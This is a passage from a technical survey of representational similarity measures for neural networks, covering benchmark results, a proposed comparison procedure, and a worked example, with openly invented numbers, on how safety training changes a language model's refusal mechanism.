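No measure is best in every domain. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, ranked first for vision. Procrustes distance was always in the top half. Results depend as much on the kind of network as on the test. On a ResNet trained on photographs, all four measures in the table detected the planted clue almost perfectly, with areas of 0.99 or 1.00.

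Small choices in preparing the representations can also change a measure's results. Dividing each representation by its overall size before computing Procrustes distance lowered the measure's result for randomised labels in BERT from 0.86 to 0.49. The size of the activations evidently carried information about how the networks had been trained, which a researcher who normalises by habit would discard.

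The individual numbers should be read with some caution. Ten networks give 45 pairs, and even if those pairs were independent, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.15, positive or negative. The pairs aren't independent, because each network appears in nine of them. The group tests have a chance level well above zero. With five groups of five networks, 50 of the 300 pairs are within a group, so random scores would give an area of about 0.17. With two groups, it would be about 0.44.

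Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that their test design is limited because nobody fully controls what a network learns. If a measure fails to separate two groups of networks, the measure may be insensitive, or training may not have made the groups differ internally as intended. They checked the networks' accuracy to make the second explanation less likely. All the tests except the one on layers use only the last hidden layer.

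### Results since ReSi

Most measures compare one layer with one other layer. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine several layers of each network before comparing them. They turn each layer's centred matrix of inner products, C, into a table of probabilities for a random walk between the N inputs:

P = 1/N + αC,

where 1/N is added to every entry and α is the largest number that leaves no entry negative. In the original four-input layer, α is 1/8. A walk at A then stays there with probability 0.5, moves to B or C with probability 0.25 each, and never moves to D, the opposite corner. Multiplying the tables of several layers gives the probabilities for a walk that takes one step in each layer, so two inputs end up strongly linked if the layers between them provide a path. The score is the CKA of the two networks' products.

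On ReSi's accuracy test, this raised the correlation for BERT from −0.06 with ordinary CKA to 0.43. The best earlier measure had reached 0.35. For SmolLM2, a larger language model, a variant based on distance correlation reached 0.74 on output probabilities, against 0.57 for the best earlier measure. On Ding and colleagues' challenge, the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers.

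These are real gains on tests where other measures had failed, but they are uneven. For BERT's output probabilities, the new scores were 0.38 and 0.40, below the 0.56 of an older neighbour-based measure, and Khandait and Gerken describe their results on graphs as mixed. The method also requires researchers to choose which layers to use. Layers spread across the whole network worked best for accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for output probabilities. A researcher with a new pair of models would have to make this choice without a benchmark to show which option works.

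Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, used a test by design on a larger scale. They took 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet, and grouped them into families by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each measure they computed

d′ = (mean similarity within families − mean similarity between families) / typical spread,

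where the typical spread is the square root of the average of the two variances.

| Measure | d′ for model families |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit a map from one network to the other, those with more flexible maps separate networks less well. Soft matching separates them best, followed by Procrustes and then linear regression. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested whether the measures could tell visual regions apart in brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 pictures.

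Whether a high d′ is a merit depends on the purpose. On this evidence, RSA is better than CCA for identifying a model's family. But someone who holds that linear changes don't count could accept the same numbers and conclude that the families differ mainly in ways that don't matter. Wu and colleagues leave open whether CCA's low d′ values reflect a real similarity between the families or a weakness of the method.

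Wu and colleagues also fused the measures into one. Their procedure links each model to its nearest neighbours under every measure and strengthens the links that appear under several measures. This raised d′ to 12.42 for models and 21.45 for brain regions, whereas simply averaging the scores did not produce a similar improvement. Part of the increase may occur because fusion pulls neighbours together, which tightens any clusters already present. Researchers also cannot state a single invariance for a fused score, and Wu and colleagues say that the individual measures are still needed to find out which property of the representations is responsible.

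### A procedure for a single comparison

Benchmarks rank measures on average, but a researcher usually wants to know whether one measure can answer one question about two particular models. Klabunde and colleagues call for a shared set of best practices. The procedure below is based on the studies described so far and is not an established standard.

1. Name the changes that the comparison should ignore, with a reason for each.
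2. Apply those changes to a real network, let the other weights compensate, and check that neither the outputs nor the score changes.
3. Apply changes that should count, such as deleting a low-variance direction that the network uses, and check that the score moves.
4. Measure what each representation can predict that the other cannot, in both directions.
5. Repeat the comparison with untrained networks, shuffled inputs, other training runs and other sets of inputs.
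6. Confirm any claimed difference by a causal intervention.

The architecture is a good starting point for the first step, because it determines which changes the rest of the network can undo. Theus and colleagues sort the parts of a transformer by which changes can be undone.

| Where the activations come from | Changes that other weights can undo |
|---|---|
| Hidden neurons after GELU, a smooth nonlinearity | Reordering |
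| Hidden neurons after ReLU | Reordering, and splitting a neuron into several that share its output |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard length | Any rotation or reflection |
| Queries and keys, which determine where an attention head looks | Any invertible linear map of the queries, with a matching map of the keys |
| Values, which determine what the head copies | Any invertible linear map |

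So no single invariance suits a whole transformer. By this criterion, one would match single neurons after a GELU, use Procrustes distance or CKA on the residual stream, and use CCA on the values of an attention head. But *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that some ways of encoding word position restrict the changes allowed to queries and keys. The purpose of the comparison can also override the architecture. For example, a researcher studying how fast a new readout learns should use a measure that counts stretching as a difference.

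The second step guards against mistakes in that reasoning. For example, rotating a residual stream without changing the outputs requires rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and *ARO* (2026) stresses that the rotation must be the same from the first embedding to the output layer. If the outputs then change by more than rounding error, the network doesn't have the supposed symmetry. Rotating the stream without the compensating changes to the matrices is a useful control. The outputs should then change a lot, and if they don't, the test was too weak to show anything.

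The third step yields a detection limit. Suppose one deletes a principal component that holds a share f of a layer's variance. The normalised Procrustes distance between the old and new versions is

√(2 − 2√(1 − f)),

which is roughly √f when f is small. If two training runs with different seeds are typically 0.30 apart, a deletion stands out from that background only if the component holds about 9 per cent of the variance or more. The researcher should choose the direction to delete by its effect on the outputs, since directions chosen by variance would favour measures that weight by variance.

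### Prediction in both directions

Two-way prediction is a separate step because most scores have no direction. CKA, RSA and mutual nearest-neighbour overlap give the same number whichever network comes first. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) observes that they can therefore show how much two models agree, but not which of them has something extra. Bidirectional stitching is one way to find out which does, and regression is a simpler one. If one network has both neurons of the original four-input layer and another has only the first, regression from the larger network to the smaller explains all the variance, and regression in the other direction explains 50 per cent.

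The smaller network would predict 99 per cent in the stretched layer, so the researcher should also report how well each property relevant to the question can be recovered.

Information imbalance avoids fitting a map. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) describes it as follows. Find each input's nearest neighbour in representation A, look up how that neighbour ranks by distance in representation B, average the ranks, and rescale them so that 0 means perfect prediction and 1 means none. Then do the same from B to A. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) gives a key to the possible results:

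| A to B | B to A | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | The same information |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Separate information |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | A contains B |
| About 0.5 | About 0.5 | Partly shared information |

Because it uses distances, information imbalance needs the deletion test as much as CKA does.

### What counts as causal confirmation

The usual intervention is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. To compare two models, researchers give both the same input and copy activations from a source model into the other. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that this tests whether the copied activations are enough to produce the source model's behaviour in the other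 model.

A single successful patch is weak evidence, since a large enough disturbance can change almost any output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for showing that patching restores the behaviour, that removing the component destroys it, and that the effect holds on new examples. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that interventions along particular directions made models refuse more often and, as a control, compared them with interventions along random directions of the same length.

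### Did further training change how a model refuses?

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly in the training that follows their initial training on text. A similarity score might seem able to show whether a further round of this training changes how a model decides to refuse, or only how often it refuses. Previous studies give reason to expect either result.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained further. For each version, they computed a refusal direction, the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with the others, whereas a direction for true and false statements, computed in a similar way, hardly changed between versions. They then added refusal directions to the final model's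 activations while it read 100 harmless requests. The model refused all of them with its own direction added, but only 8 with the base model's.

This suggests a change in mechanism, but the base model's refusal direction may instead be a poor estimate of whatever that model uses to refuse, since it refused only 21 per cent of harmful requests. Adding the direction to the base model itself produced refusals only 59 per cent of the time. In an intermediate version of the model, adding it produced refusals 85 per cent of the time, which is hard to explain if the mechanism changed completely.

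*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for a different skill, keeping track of which object is in which box. In Llama-7B, a set of 72 attention heads could do this as well as the whole model. In three versions with further training, the same heads alone kept 88 to 97 per cent of the full model's performance, while random sets of heads scored about zero. Copying activations from the further-trained versions into the original model improved its performance. Further training had mainly strengthened an existing mechanism, although in two of the versions it had also added heads to that mechanism.

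The training method may also matter. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three base models to refuse. In all three models, the method that included written reasoning produced a refusal direction unlike those from the other two methods, and patching showed that different components drove the refusals. They also reported that 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same model, which is a useful measure of noise.

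### The procedure applied, with invented numbers

The numbers from here on are invented, except those that follow from the Procrustes formula. Suppose a chat model called Before refuses 700 of 1,000 harmful requests. Another round of safety training turns it into a model called After, which refuses the same 700 and 250 more. Three explanations could account for the additional refusals.

- Better recognition: After detects harm in requests where Before did not, and then decides as before.
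- Lower threshold: both models detect the same signs of harm, but After needs less of them to refuse.
- New route: After refuses because of something that played no part in Before's refusals, such as the wording of the request.

The researcher decides in advance to compare the residual stream at a middle layer, over all the tokens of the request. Rotation should not count as a difference there, so Procrustes distance is a reasonable first choice. Rotating the stream and all the connected weights leaves every refusal unchanged and gives a distance of 0, so the measure passes the second step.

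Procrustes distance fails the third test. Before's refusal direction accounts for 0.4 per cent of the variance. Deleting it cuts refusals of harmful requests from 70 to 6 per cent but changes the Procrustes distance by only about 0.06, while two runs of the safety training with different seeds are 0.30 apart. Before and After are 0.32 apart, but we can't infer anything about refusal from that distance, because the measure could not have detected the loss of the whole refusal direction.

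In the fourth step, the researcher therefore tests whether a linear readout can separate the 250 newly refused requests from 250 harmless ones. The readout gets 95 per cent of held-out requests right from After's activations. If it gets 62 per cent right from Before's, and 60 per cent from an untrained network's, then Before had hardly any linearly usable information about the harm in these requests, which favours better recognition as the explanation. If it gets 93 per cent right from Before's, the information was already there, and the other two explanations become more likely. The researcher also runs the same test on the 700 requests that both models refuse, to see whether After has lost any information that Before had. The result is weak evidence until other request sets and a second training run give similar figures.

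Patching then distinguishes between the three explanations. The table shows what share of the 250 newly refused requests the receiving model refuses after each swap.

| What the researcher copies | Better recognition (%) | Lower threshold (%) | New route (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After's value along Before's refusal direction, into Before | 82 | 7 | 9 |
| All of After's activations at the layer, into Before | 88 | 9 | 86 |
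| All of Before's activations at the layer, into After | 14 | 91 | 12 |
| After's value along a random direction, into Before | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the first column, the old refusal direction accounts for the difference, and Before's later layers respond to it as After's do. In the second, copying activations from either model to the other has little effect, so the change must be in the later layers. In the third, copying all the activations transfers the refusals but copying only the old direction does not, so something else at that layer is responsible. A crosscoder could then suggest which features to test. If answers flipped between identical runs as often as Nguyen and colleagues found, about 7 per cent of the time, the figures of 7 and 9 would not be evidence of any effect.

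A new route that begins after the chosen layer would also produce the figures in the second column. To check for this, the researcher sets After's value along the refusal direction to its average for harmless requests. Most of the refusals should disappear if the threshold is lower, but remain if there is a late new route. The researcher must also confirm that the models still share coordinates, for example by copying After's activations into Before on the 700 requests that both refuse. If Before stopped refusing those, a failed swap on the other 250 would be uninformative.

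If the results matched the first column, the researcher could report that this training changed which requests the middle layer marks as harmful but left the later use of that signal largely intact. The report should state that the comparison ignored rotations of the residual stream, that the whole-layer score could not have detected the loss of a direction carrying less than about 9 per cent of the variance, and that the readouts could find only linearly encoded information. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the report should add that the comparison stopped at the end of the request, before the reasoning began.
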